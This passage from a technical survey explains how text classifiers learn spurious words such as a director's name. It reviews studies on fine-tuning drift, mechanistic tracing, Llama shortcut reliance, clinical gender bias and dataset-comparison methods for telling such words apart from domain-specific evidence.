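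Class labels can also correlate with stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of" that carry little meaning alone. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) gave classifiers only the stop words of each text, and the classifiers still predicted the class significantly better than chance. Classifiers could do well on texts from the same source without these words, and using them could reduce accuracy on texts from elsewhere. The study tested correlations already present in real datasets, whereas many experiments plant artificial ones. It doesn't show that every stop word is spurious, and common stop-word lists include "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

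### Why training rewards any word that predicts

For logistic regression, the rule by which training adjusts a word's weight shows why meaning plays no part. Let yᵢ be 1 if review i is positive and 0 if it is negative, pᵢ the predicted probability that it is positive, and xᵢ the number of times the word occurs in it. Each step changes the weight by

step size × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) × xᵢ

A word's weight rises with each positive review that contains it and falls with each negative one, in proportion to the prediction's error. If all weights start at zero, every prediction is 0.5. The 50 invented Spielberg reviews, 45 of them positive, then contribute 45 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 20, so the weight of "Spielberg" rises. For "delicious", with 54 positive reviews out of 60, the same calculation gives 24.

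Genuine words slow this growth but may not stop it. Suppose that words like "gripping" have brought the probability of the correct label to 0.95 in 40 of the 50 Spielberg reviews. The other ten are positive but mildly worded, and their predictions are still at 0.5. The sum is now 35 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.05 = 6.5, which is still above zero. The name keeps gaining weight because it helps with the ten reviews whose other words don't clearly show that they are positive.

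This is a good strategy on more reviews from the same source, since a mildly worded Spielberg review probably is positive. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on data like the training data, which implies that relying on the feature can improve performance on such data.

In their 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues found that making a model larger could increase its reliance on spurious cues like the name, even though larger models can represent subtler patterns. They studied overparameterized models, which are large enough to fit every training example exactly. To give minority groups more weight in training, they divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. For example, if five of 1,000 training reviews were negative ones about Spielberg, the loss on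 each of those five would be multiplied by 200.

With this weighting, a small model did fairly well on the minority groups, but a large one did not. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the researchers widened the network, its training error fell to zero. Its average error on new photographs also fell, but its worst-group error rose above 60%.

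The proposed explanation is that a large model can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorize the heavily weighted minority examples. A small model cannot memorize them, so it has to find a pattern that works for all groups. With film reviews, a large model could keep treating "Spielberg" as praise and fit the five hostile reviews through odd phrases that occur nowhere else. Those phrases would not help it classify new hostile reviews.

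Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples support this account. When the majority groups made up 90% of the data and the spurious feature was less noisy than the genuine one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made all the groups the same size, large models did best. The real data were images, so the figures may not carry over to text. Increasing model size made one standard remedy, giving minority groups extra weight, fail. But size does not explain why models learn spurious features in the first place, because without that extra weight worst-group error was high at every size.

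### How fine-tuning changes a word's neighbours

Fine-tuning can damage a pre-trained model's knowledge of what words mean, which might otherwise protect a model such as BERT from learning spurious words. Chew and colleagues investigated this damage in RoBERTa, using Amazon product reviews and Jigsaw, a set of comments from the CivilComments collection. They filtered the training texts so that every review containing "book" was positive, every review containing "movie" was negative and every comment containing "people" was toxic.

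The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar lists are neighbours. Chew and colleagues fed in each word by itself and compared its list with those of every other word in the vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while "book" had moved next to "perfect" and "remarkable". The output layer is therefore unlikely to separate the spurious words from the genuine ones around them. The words shifted in the same way, but less, when only 80% or 90% of the reviews with each word had the chosen label.

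To measure the drift, the researchers defined a spurious score:

score = (1/K) × Σ | f*(old neighbour i) − f*(new neighbour i) |

To score a word, the researchers took its K = 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. f* is the probability of the positive (or toxic) class that a reference model gives to each neighbour alone. For the planted experiments, the reference model was trained on unfiltered data. "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which the researchers had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 both times.

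Naturally occurring correlations had similar effects. In SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" changed from similar-looking names such as "spiegel" and "rosenberg" to words like "exquisite" and "remarkable". In Jigsaw, the neighbours of "Canada" changed from other countries to words including "hypocrisy" and "stupid", because 94% of the comments that mentioned Canada were toxic.

This suggests a way to separate "delicious" from "Spielberg". A pre-trained model probably already places "delicious" near other words of praise, so fine-tuning on restaurant reviews need not move it far, whereas a director's name would have to move much further. The comparison with "film" doesn't test this idea, because "film" is neutral. Genuine words whose sentiment depends on the domain could also be a problem. For example, fine-tuning on e-book reviews has to make "typo" negative, which might move it as far as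 a spurious word.

Results on the original datasets do not rule out that worry. Chew and colleagues ranked words by their scores and asked people to judge the top ones. They had no clean data for a reference model, so they used the fine-tuned model itself. On SST-2, the judges agreed that 60% of the top ten words and 53% of the top 50 were spurious, compared with 40% and 32% for the method of Wang and colleagues, which requires datasets from several domains. On Amazon reviews, the new method's precision was 50% for the top ten and 40% for the top 50. About half of the flagged words were therefore not judged spurious, and some of the judgments that did confirm a word are debatable. The judges accepted "not" as spurious in film reviews and "average" in product reviews, although replacing "average" with "excellent" would change a reviewer's verdict.

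The proposed remedy, called NFL for "doN't Forget your Language", limits how much fine-tuning can change the pre-trained model. One version freezes the model and trains only the output layer. A second penalizes changes to the words' representations, and a third penalizes changes to the model's parameters. The last version, prompt tuning, leaves the model unchanged and trains extra inputs that accompany every text. In the table, "biased" is the accuracy on texts with the planted correlations, and "robust" is the accuracy on unfiltered texts that contain at least one of the planted words.

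| Training method | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| NFL, frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| NFL, penalty on representations | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| NFL, penalty on parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| NFL, prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
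| Fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did little better than chance on the robust test, while the best versions of NFL came within three percentage points of a model trained on unfiltered data. The frozen model's low accuracy on the biased texts shows that constraining a model too much also hurts performance. Such a constraint applies to every word, so it may also limit what the model can learn about useful words like "typo" or "unpredictable". The planted correlations were also perfect, which makes the problem much more severe than in most real data.

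### Tracing an actor's name through a model

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced how a name in a particular review changes the prediction inside GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A word's neighbours don't show this. They took film reviews from IMDb, cut them to two sentences and replaced some of the actors' names. One arbitrarily chosen actor, whom they called "Good", appeared only in positive training reviews, and another, "Bad", only in negative ones. They left the rest of each review unchanged, so any effect on a prediction had to come from the name.

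Planting the names in about 0.3% of 24,862 training reviews was enough to mislead GPT-2. The model correctly classified 84.1% of the positive test reviews with their original names but only 54.3% with the Bad actor's name. For negative reviews, the Good actor's name reduced accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. At a frequency of 0.1%, even a name that matched the correct label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

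Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to locate the cause. They ran the model on a positive review containing the Bad actor's name, then on the same review with a random name that had no link to either label. They then repeated the first run but replaced one component's output with its output from the random-name run. If the prediction moved towards "positive", that component had been passing on the effect of the name.

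A few attention heads in the later layers, mainly head 2 in layer 11, mattered most. An attention head copies information from some tokens to others. Early layers added information to the representation of the name, and these heads then carried the result to the position where the model makes its prediction, pushing it towards a label. To check this account, the researchers gave the model reviews with a random name but copied in the relevant signals from its run with the Bad actor's name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. The Bad actor's name itself had lowered it to 63.5%, so the identified components accounted for just over half of the drop.

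When the researchers switched off the responsible heads, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, down from 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The fix worked less well for the Good actor's name, which still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points. The researchers also warn that other heads can take over the function of those switched off.

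They also turned the finding into an importance score. For each influential head, the score multiplies the head's attention to a token by how strongly the information it takes from that token favours one label, then adds up the results. This separated planted names from random ones better than two established methods did, and it needed only one run of the model per text, while one of those methods needed 3,000. However, the score cannot identify which words are spurious. It measures how much the model relies on a token, so an actor's name, which should not affect the label, can score as highly as a legitimate clue like "delicious". On reviews without planted names, words like "good" also received high scores.

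### Do larger language models resist shortcuts after fine-tuning?

Larger language models are trained on far more text than GPT-2 or BERT, and developers can fine-tune them as classifiers in the same way. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared BERT with three models from Meta: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They planted seven kinds of shortcut, only some of which were particular words.

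For the simplest spurious pattern, they inserted "honestly" into texts at a rate that rose with the label. In Go Emotions, a dataset of short texts, they added it to none of the neutral texts, a third of those expressing amusement, two thirds of those expressing joy and all of those expressing excitement. A second version used 15 expressions such as "frankly speaking". In another, each text began by saying that it was written in a particular country or city, and countries were more common for the more intense emotions. The test texts named places absent from the training texts, so the models could not succeed by memorizing names.

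For the style shortcuts, a language model rewrote the texts in formal or casual English, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The last two shortcuts concerned topics. The task was to predict a reviewer's rating of a beer's mouthfeel, and each review also contained a passage about the beer's aroma or appearance. In one version, the extra passage was about aroma when the mouthfeel rating was higher and about appearance when it was lower. In the other, the extra passage was always about aroma, and the aroma rating matched the mouthfeel rating.

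Zhou and colleagues tested each model on texts that followed the training pattern and on texts that changed it so the shortcut became misleading. The table shows how much the macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, fell from the first test to the second.

| Shortcut | Type | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (emotions) | word | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 15 similar expressions (emotions) | words | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
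| Country or city (emotions) | category of words | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Formal or casual (emotions) | style | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway (emotions) | style | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Aroma or appearance (beer) | topic | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Opinion of the aroma (beer) | sentiment about another topic | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The Llama models usually relied less on the planted words than BERT did, and the places had almost no effect on them, but style still misled them badly. A developer who checked only for suspicious words could miss the shortcuts that affected these models most. The drops compare a test where the pattern helps the model with one where it hurts, so they measure reliance on the shortcut, not the accuracy a user would lose in practice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may also have changed the correct label of some lukewarm reviews.

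The result for opinions of the aroma matters for domain-specific words because it shows that a word can be genuine evidence for one task and spurious for a closely related one, even in the same text. "Incredible smell" is real praise, and it would be good evidence of a favourable verdict in a general beer review, but here it describes a property other than the one being rated.

Larger or newer models were not always more robust. Llama 3 relied more on the opinion of the aroma than Llama 2 7B did, and its drop for formal and casual style on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops was 0.25, compared with 0.03 for Llama 2 7B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model may detect subtle patterns that a weaker one misses. That is plausible, but the Llama models differ in training data and design as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Some results also varied widely between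 runs, and the largest drop, 0.56 for Llama 2 13B with "honestly" on Yelp, was not statistically significant.

### Can a model take a shortcut without any fine-tuning?

Many developers no longer fine-tune a classifier. Instead, they describe the task to a language model in a prompt, sometimes with a few labelled examples, which can also contain spurious correlations. In *Large Language Models Can Be Lazy Learners* (2023), Tang, Kong and colleagues tested the effect of such correlations by planting simple patterns in a prompt's labelled examples. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that models pick up shortcuts from a prompt, although the patterns were cruder than those Zhou and colleagues used.

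A model prompted without examples has seen none of the dataset's labels, so it cannot have learned from them that "Spielberg" means "positive". But it may still have associations from its earlier training. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) measured how one such association, between gender and disease, affects a model's answers about medical records. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a hospital discharge summary, stated the patient's gender, and asked whether the patient had a given disease. They asked each question twice, changing the stated gender but not the summary.

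The answer changed in 25.1% of cases across 16 diseases. The rate was highest for hypertension, at 53.5% (284 of 531 records), and lowest for gout, at 9.7%. Sakib and colleagues treat every change as a sign of error, because the evidence in the record is the same both times. Gender can be weak evidence for some diseases, but the model was probably not making sensible use of it, since gout is more common in men and its answers changed least often. The model's task was also to judge what the record showed.

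The wording of the prompt also had some influence, and the overall rate was 21.2% with a rephrased prompt. In a separate test, the model had to determine from a patient's social history whether the patient used drugs. Deleting mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of its answers. These effects came from words, whereas the largest statistically significant drops for the Llama models in the earlier experiments came from style.

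Telling the model to use only documented clinical findings corrected 12.9% of its wrong answers but made 2.8% of its correct ones wrong. Because most answers had been correct, this added 126 errors overall. Sakib and colleagues propose a method that adjusts some answers according to how the model's preference changes from layer to layer, but this only reduced the share of answers that changed with gender from 25.1% to 21.5%.

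All the models in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 are likely to have, so the rates can't be applied to those systems. For GPT-4, a larger but old model, Sakib and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues in which changing only a patient's gender or race affected the model's ability to rank the correct diagnosis first in 37% of cases.

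## Can comparing datasets separate the two kinds of word?

A developer with a second labelled dataset for the same task can measure the classifier's accuracy on it, which gives one number for the whole classifier, or compare how important each word is in the two datasets. Researchers have used both methods to look for spurious words. Domain-specific words like "delicious" complicate both, because they can disappear from the new texts along with the spurious ones.

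### Why accuracy may fall on a second dataset

An ordinary test set shares the shortcuts of the training texts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, therefore recommends testing on at least one more dataset and checking that the accuracy doesn't come mostly from differences in text length. If accuracy holds up on texts that someone else collected in a different way, the classifier probably doesn't depend much on the quirks of one collection. But accuracy often falls, as it did when Harkare and colleagues moved their BERT from hotel to film reviews, and shortcuts are only one possible reason for the drop.

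One reason is that vocabulary differs between datasets. Words like "delicious", which a classifier learns from restaurant reviews, are rare in reviews of kitchen products, and the classifier has had little chance to learn that "leaks" is a complaint.

The people who labelled the second dataset may also have followed a different rule. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In that dataset, "toxic" meant rude or disrespectful remarks likely to make someone leave the conversation. They tested the classifier on tweets from two other collections, which had separate labels for abusive, hateful, sexist and racist content. It transferred best to the abusive tweets and worst to the sexist ones. A classifier that doesn't flag a politely worded sexist tweet may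 be correct under the Wikipedia definition.

Merging labels can reduce such differences but doesn't remove them. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) reduced the labels of hate-speech datasets in 14 languages to "hate" and "not hate". They still list annotation schemes and topics among the influences they could only partly control. *xList-Hate* (2026) also attributes poor transfer between hate-speech datasets both to differing definitions and to shortcuts that classifiers learn from one dataset.

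Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also found evidence of such dataset-specific learning. They sorted the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics with a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Eleven of these topics concerned the running of Wikipedia, with words such as "page", "edit" and "delete", and covered 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. After the researchers removed these comments from the training data, the classifier did as well as before on Wikipedia and better on the tweets, both at catching abuse and at letting harmless messages through.

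This is better evidence than the original fall in accuracy, because the researchers changed what the classifier could learn and saw the effect. Removing the comments also raised the share of toxic texts in the training data, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because changing only the ratio of toxic to harmless comments improved the classifier on one kind of tweet and made it worse on the other.

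The new texts may also be harder, as in the comparison between HANS and MNLI mentioned earlier. For that comparison, Joshi and colleagues selected MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the words in the second sentence also occur in the first. They tested the same MNLI-trained models on these pairs and on HANS.

| Model and test pairs | Accuracy where the second sentence follows | Accuracy where it does not | Gap (points) |
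|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% | 86.3 |
| BERT, MNLI | 96.4% | 82.5% | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 97.1% | 93.6% | 3.5 |

A model that relied on shared words would do well in the first column and badly in the second. RoBERTa-large shows this pattern on HANS but barely on MNLI. Unfamiliar grammar, such as the passives in HANS, may explain the difference.

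The two explanations are compatible, since a model that can't interpret a passive sentence may fall back on counting shared words. The models' scores on the MNLI pairs may also be inflated, because up to a fifth of the words in the second sentence can be new, and these can include a "not" or "never" that gives the answer away. So neither result isolates the effect of the shortcut, and a developer who looked only at HANS could easily overestimate how much it matters on ordinary text.

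### Splitting a fall into its causes

Researchers have developed several ways to work out how much of a fall each cause explains. To allow for harder texts, one can train another model on the new domain and see how well it does there. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the original domain the source and the new one the target, and define two drops:

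source drop = (trained on source, tested on source) − (trained on source, tested on target)

target drop = (trained on target, tested on target) − (trained on source, tested on target)

The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the two models' scores in their own domains. In Harkare and colleagues' experiment, BERT's F1 fell from 0.96 on hotel reviews to 0.73 on film reviews, a source drop of 0.23. If a BERT trained on film reviews were to score 0.90 on them, the target drop would be 0.17, and the remaining 0.06 would be due to film reviews being harder.

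Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for more than 14,000 combinations of model, source and target. The difference in difficulty between domains accounted for 83% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops on sentence pairs from MNLI, but only 34% on sentiment in product and airline reviews. On those reviews, RoBERTa-large's F1 averaged 95.8 within a domain and 92.8 across domains, but its worst target drop was 19.8 points.

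They also prompted GPT-4, now an old model, with four labelled reviews instead of fine-tuning it. Its worst source drop in sentiment was 11.0 points, but its worst target drop was only 2.0. A developer who looked only at the source drop would have blamed the labelled examples in the prompt, but replacing them with examples from the new domain would hardly have helped.

The target drop still can't distinguish missing domain words from shortcuts. In the sentiment experiments, fine-tuned models had larger target drops where the two domains' word frequencies differed more, with a correlation of 0.73. The models may have lacked the new domain's vocabulary, but a change of vocabulary also removes the spurious words that a model has learned to use. The comparison model can also rely on spurious words. A model trained on film reviews can learn that "Spielberg" means praise, which may raise its score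 on film reviews and so increase the target drop of a model trained on hotel reviews.

The comparison model may also be weak because it had little training data. Calderon and colleagues gave every domain in a task the same amount, but this isn't always possible. In Bokaei and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on Indonesian tweets scored 79 on Persian tweets, while one trained on Persian tweets scored 80, a target drop of only one point. But the Persian model was trained on about 1,000 hateful tweets and the Indonesian one on about 4,500.

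A change in the mix of classes can also lower F1, even if the classifier is just as good at telling the classes apart. Suppose that a fake-news detector catches 90 of 100 fake articles and wrongly flags 10 of 100 genuine ones. F1 is

2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

which gives 180 / (180 + 10 + 10) = 0.90. With 500 genuine articles and the same error rates, the detector wrongly flags 50 of them, and F1 falls to 180 / (180 + 50 + 10) = 0.75.

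Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, separated the effect of the class mix from a real loss of ability. He trained a linear classifier on political news from a popular fake-news corpus and tested it on other topics from the same corpus, where F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. He then discarded genuine test articles at random until the class mix matched the reference mix. Averaged over repeated draws, F1 was 0.94. Most of the drop therefore came from the change in class mix and a decision threshold that no longer suited it.

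Verma concluded that the real loss was the 5.2-point fall in average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks fake articles above genuine ones. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, but it falls when genuine articles make up more of the test set. He calculated it before discarding any genuine articles, so the real loss may have been smaller. The correction made much less difference for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, whose F1 was still only 0.69 with the classes matched.

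### Are the texts new, or do the same words mean something else?

For the question of spurious words, a more promising approach is to ask whether the texts have changed or the link between text and label has. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that one can compare that link only on inputs that both datasets contain. They therefore define a set of shared inputs, weighted towards those that are common in both. With A as the old dataset, B as the new one and loss as the measure of error, the change is a sum of three parts:

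loss on B − loss on A =

(loss on shared inputs, labelled as in A − loss on A)

\+ (loss on shared inputs, labelled as in B − loss on shared inputs, labelled as in A)

\+ (loss on B − loss on shared inputs, labelled as in B)

The first part is large if the shared inputs were among the harder ones in A. The second is large if similar inputs now have different labels. The third is large if B contains many inputs that were rare in A and that the model performs badly on. To find the shared inputs, Cai and colleagues train another classifier to predict which dataset an input came from, and give the most weight to inputs whose origin it can't predict.

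The method was demonstrated on census records and satellite images, and it would be harder to apply to reviews. Words like "pasta" and "kettle" show which dataset a review came from, so a restaurant dataset and a kitchen dataset would share few inputs. The method can also compare texts by a chosen feature, such as whether they contain a certain word, instead of by their full wording.

Even a perfect split wouldn't show which words are spurious, because it separates changes in the texts from changes in the link between text and label, and either kind can involve both spurious and genuine words. If "delicious" and "Spielberg" both vanish from the new texts, the effect of losing them is attributed to changes in the texts. If "unpredictable" turns from praise into a complaint, the effect is attributed to the changed link, and so is the effect of "Spielberg" if the director's new films get bad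 reviews.

Other methods look for more specific causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides the change in performance among particular shifts in the data, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups on which performance has fallen sharply, but someone has to set a minimum size in advance, and the few kitchen reviews that contain "delicious" would probably fall below it. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) tries to trace a fall to individual variables, but says that analysing text directly will need more work.

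### Comparing the importance of each word

Wang and colleagues compare the datasets word by word, without relying on accuracy. In their first step, they run a fine-tuned BERT on every text and record how much attention the marker in front of the text pays to each token. They weight this attention a by the probability of the label that the model predicts:

weighted attention = a × P(positive) if the model predicts "positive"

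weighted attention = −a × P(negative) if it predicts "negative"

If "Spielberg" has an attention of 0.3 in a review that the model calls positive with a probability of 0.9, it gets 0.27 for that review. In a review that the model calls negative with a probability of 0.8, the same attention would count as −0.24. The researchers average these values for each word t over the dataset and divide the average by the sum of the averages for all words, which gives a share I(t). They then take the logarithm and subtract a penalty for rare words:

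score(t) = log I(t) − λ / log(1 + c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a word that occurs only a few times could get a very high score by chance.

The paper leaves some details unclear. Its text divides the total weighted attention by the number of all tokens in the dataset, which favours frequent words, but its pseudocode divides by the number of times the word occurs. A word like "terrible", which appears mostly in texts with negative predictions, could have a negative average, and a negative share has no logarithm. The important words that the paper lists for its three datasets include "terrific" and "heartfelt" for film reviews and "Awesome" and "attentive" for Yelp, and none of the listed words is a complaint.

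In the second step, Wang and colleagues apply the same model to two datasets, A and B. They rescale the scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1, then subtract:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

difference(t) = rescaled score in A − rescaled score in B

The words with the largest differences are the suspected shortcuts in A. For suspects in B, the researchers subtract the other way round.

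An invented example shows how much a word's score can depend on its rarity. Suppose A holds film reviews and B restaurant reviews, and "great", "delicious" and "Spielberg" each have a share of 0.002 in both. The model therefore gives the three words equal attention wherever they occur, and only their counts differ. With λ = 6 and natural logarithms, "Spielberg" scores −6.21 − 6 / log 51 = −7.74 in the film reviews, where it occurs 50 times, and −6.21 − 6 / log 2 = −14.87 in the restaurant reviews, where it occurs once. If the lowest and highest scores in both datasets are −16 and −6, the rescaled scores are as follows.

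| Word | Count in film reviews | Score in film reviews | Count in restaurant reviews | Score in restaurant reviews | Difference, film − restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1,000 | 0.89 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0 |
| "Spielberg" | 50 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.11 | about 0.7 |
| "delicious" | 1 | 0.11 | 60 | 0.83 | about −0.7 |

"Great" correctly drops out, since it matters equally in both datasets. "Spielberg" becomes a suspect in film reviews, as it should. But "delicious" becomes an equally strong suspect in restaurant reviews, even though the model pays it the same attention everywhere. The penalty for rare words alone has produced the difference. (A word that never occurs in one of the datasets gets no score there at all, because the formula would divide by log 1, which is zero.)

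Real attention values vary, so rarity won't usually be the only influence. But the choice of penalty does affect which tokens rank highest. When Wang and colleagues raised λ from 4 to 10, only 56% of the top 50 tokens stayed the same. They say the method is not very sensitive to λ, which is fair for smaller changes, since the lists for 8 and 10 shared 92% of their tokens.

### How many of the suspects were shortcuts?

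Wang and colleagues tried this by comparing SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with Yelp reviews. They also compared Amazon reviews of kitchen products with Amazon reviews of electronics. Human annotators then judged whether each suspected word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the annotators confirmed as shortcuts.

| Dataset | After step one (importance) | After step two (comparison) |
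|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The comparison always raised the share of words that annotators confirmed as shortcuts, but on SST-2 the number rose only from one word out of 50 to two. On Yelp it rose from nine to 15. On both datasets, the annotators judged that most of the words a developer would have removed after the second step were not shortcuts.

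The comparison's apparently complete success on the kitchen reviews is less impressive because 39 of the 50 most important words were already shortcuts beforehand. These included "utensils", "thermometer" and the brand names Cuisinart and Pyrex, none of which express an opinion. The electronics reviews were also well suited to filtering out the other words. Reviewers in both datasets write about products on the same website and probably use much of the same praise, so general words like "Recommend" should matter in both, while "Pyrex" rarely appears in headphone reviews.

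In film reviews, the most important words were mostly real praise, such as "exhilarating" and "irresistible". Many such words are less common in restaurant reviews, where diners prefer "attentive" or "delicious". A method that looks for words with high importance in one dataset and low importance in the other will therefore find many of the words that praise films.

The paper acknowledges this failure and gives "ambitious" and "delicious" as examples. It therefore adds a third step, which replaces each suspect word with synonyms, to filter such words out.

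Replacing attention with a better measure of each word's influence would probably not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, which estimates each token's influence from how the prediction responds to changes in the input. With all three steps, the share of confirmed words in the top 50 was 0.34 for SST-2 and 0.60 for Yelp, compared with 0.32 and 0.56 for attention. Both methods measure how much the model uses a word, which doesn't separate spurious words from domain-specific evidence such as "delicious", because a good model should use that evidence too.

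### Does the word still predict the label where it occurs?

The comparison would be more informative if it left out the texts that don't contain the word. How important "delicious" is across all kitchen reviews depends largely on how many of them mention food. It is more useful to ask how often the kitchen reviews that do contain "delicious" are positive, and whether this differs from the rate for kitchen reviews in general:

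P(positive | word is present, new dataset) compared with P(positive | new dataset)

This is the comparison on shared inputs that Cai and colleagues recommend, with a single word as the feature. It distinguishes a word that has only become rare, like "delicious", from one that has reversed, like "unpredictable". Comparing the word's importance might miss the reversal, because the model uses the word in both datasets.

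Unfortunately, few occurrences may be left to answer the question. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 labelled kitchen reviews, half of them positive, with these counts:

| Word | Reviews with the word | Positive | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 2,000 | 1,700 (85%) | 83% to 87% |
| "delicious" | 8 | 7 (88%) | 47% to almost 100% |
| "Spielberg" | 1 | 1 (100%) | 3% to 100% |

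"Great" clearly still predicts a positive label. "Delicious" has a slightly higher rate, but with only eight reviews the developer can't rule out a true rate of 50%, the rate for kitchen reviews in general. The single review with "Spielberg" provides almost no evidence about whether that word predicts the label.

If 18 of about 20 reviews containing "delicious" were positive, the developer could rule out a 50% positive rate, even after correcting for testing 50 suspected words at once. The word appears in eight of every 10,000 reviews, so finding 20 would take about 25,000 labelled reviews. Collecting that many is realistic where customers provide star ratings, but expensive if people have to label each text by hand. "Spielberg" appears in one of every 10,000 reviews, so it would take about 200,000. Wang and colleagues had 10,000 reviews in each of their two Amazon comparison sets.

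A different second dataset could help. Grocery reviews would contain "delicious" far more often than kettle reviews do, so a developer could check the word there with fewer labels. But the developer would have to find a suitable dataset for each group of suspected words, which requires some idea of what the words mean.

Even when a word occurs often, comparing datasets can't settle whether it is spurious. "Spielberg" may well predict praise in film reviews from another website, because his films have the same reputation there, even though the name expresses no opinion. So a word that stops predicting the label is suspect, and one that starts predicting the opposite label is dangerous to rely on, but a word that keeps predicting the same label may be either genuine or spurious.

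### When both datasets have the same quirks

Comparing datasets can also make the opposite error and treat spurious words as genuine. Ravuru and Srivastava object that Wang and colleagues' method assumes a spurious pattern is missing from at least one of the datasets. They argue that this is rarely true when the pattern comes from a labeling method the datasets share.

Comparing datasets can miss a bias that both share. Crowd workers for both SNLI and MNLI tended to write contradictions with words like "never", which has an odds ratio of 2.86 for the contradiction label in MNLI. If a model gave "never" high importance in both datasets, the difference in importance would be close to zero, and the comparison would classify the word as evidence that holds everywhere, like "great". "Never" can affect whether two sentences contradict each other, but the workers' habit makes it look like stronger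 evidence than it is.

The fake-news corpus that Verma examined has a similar problem. Its genuine articles all come from Reuters and its fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the publisher's style. When Verma tested the classifier on articles from a different period in the same corpus, its performance hardly fell, presumably because the publishers had kept their house styles. A developer who treated the two periods as separate datasets would have concluded that the classifier had learned lasting features of fake news.

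The results were very different on LIAR, a separate collection of short claims rated by fact-checkers. All three classifiers Verma tested ranked the claims only slightly better than chance (0.5), with scores of 0.54 to 0.57. He calls this the decisive test. It is strong evidence that the classifiers couldn't judge truthfulness, but it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to publishers' styles. The training articles averaged around 400 words, and a classifier trained only on full articles may struggle with single claims for other reasons too.

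Comparing individual words would also miss much of what these classifiers had learned. Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights from the linear classifier's features, and its F1 within the corpus was still 0.93. The publishers' style was spread across much of the vocabulary, so no short list of suspect words could have captured it.

A similar second dataset, such as film reviews from another website, contains the words that need checking but may share the accidental correlations that made some of them spurious. A more distant one, such as reviews of kitchen products, is less likely to share those correlations, but it also lacks the words that are genuine evidence specific to film reviews.

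### Linking domain words instead of discarding them

An older line of research treats words like "delicious" as useful evidence. In *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (2007), Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira observed that people express sentiment differently in different domains, and that labelling texts for every domain would be impractical. For reviews of different types of products, they adapted structural correspondence learning, a method that Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira had introduced in 2006.

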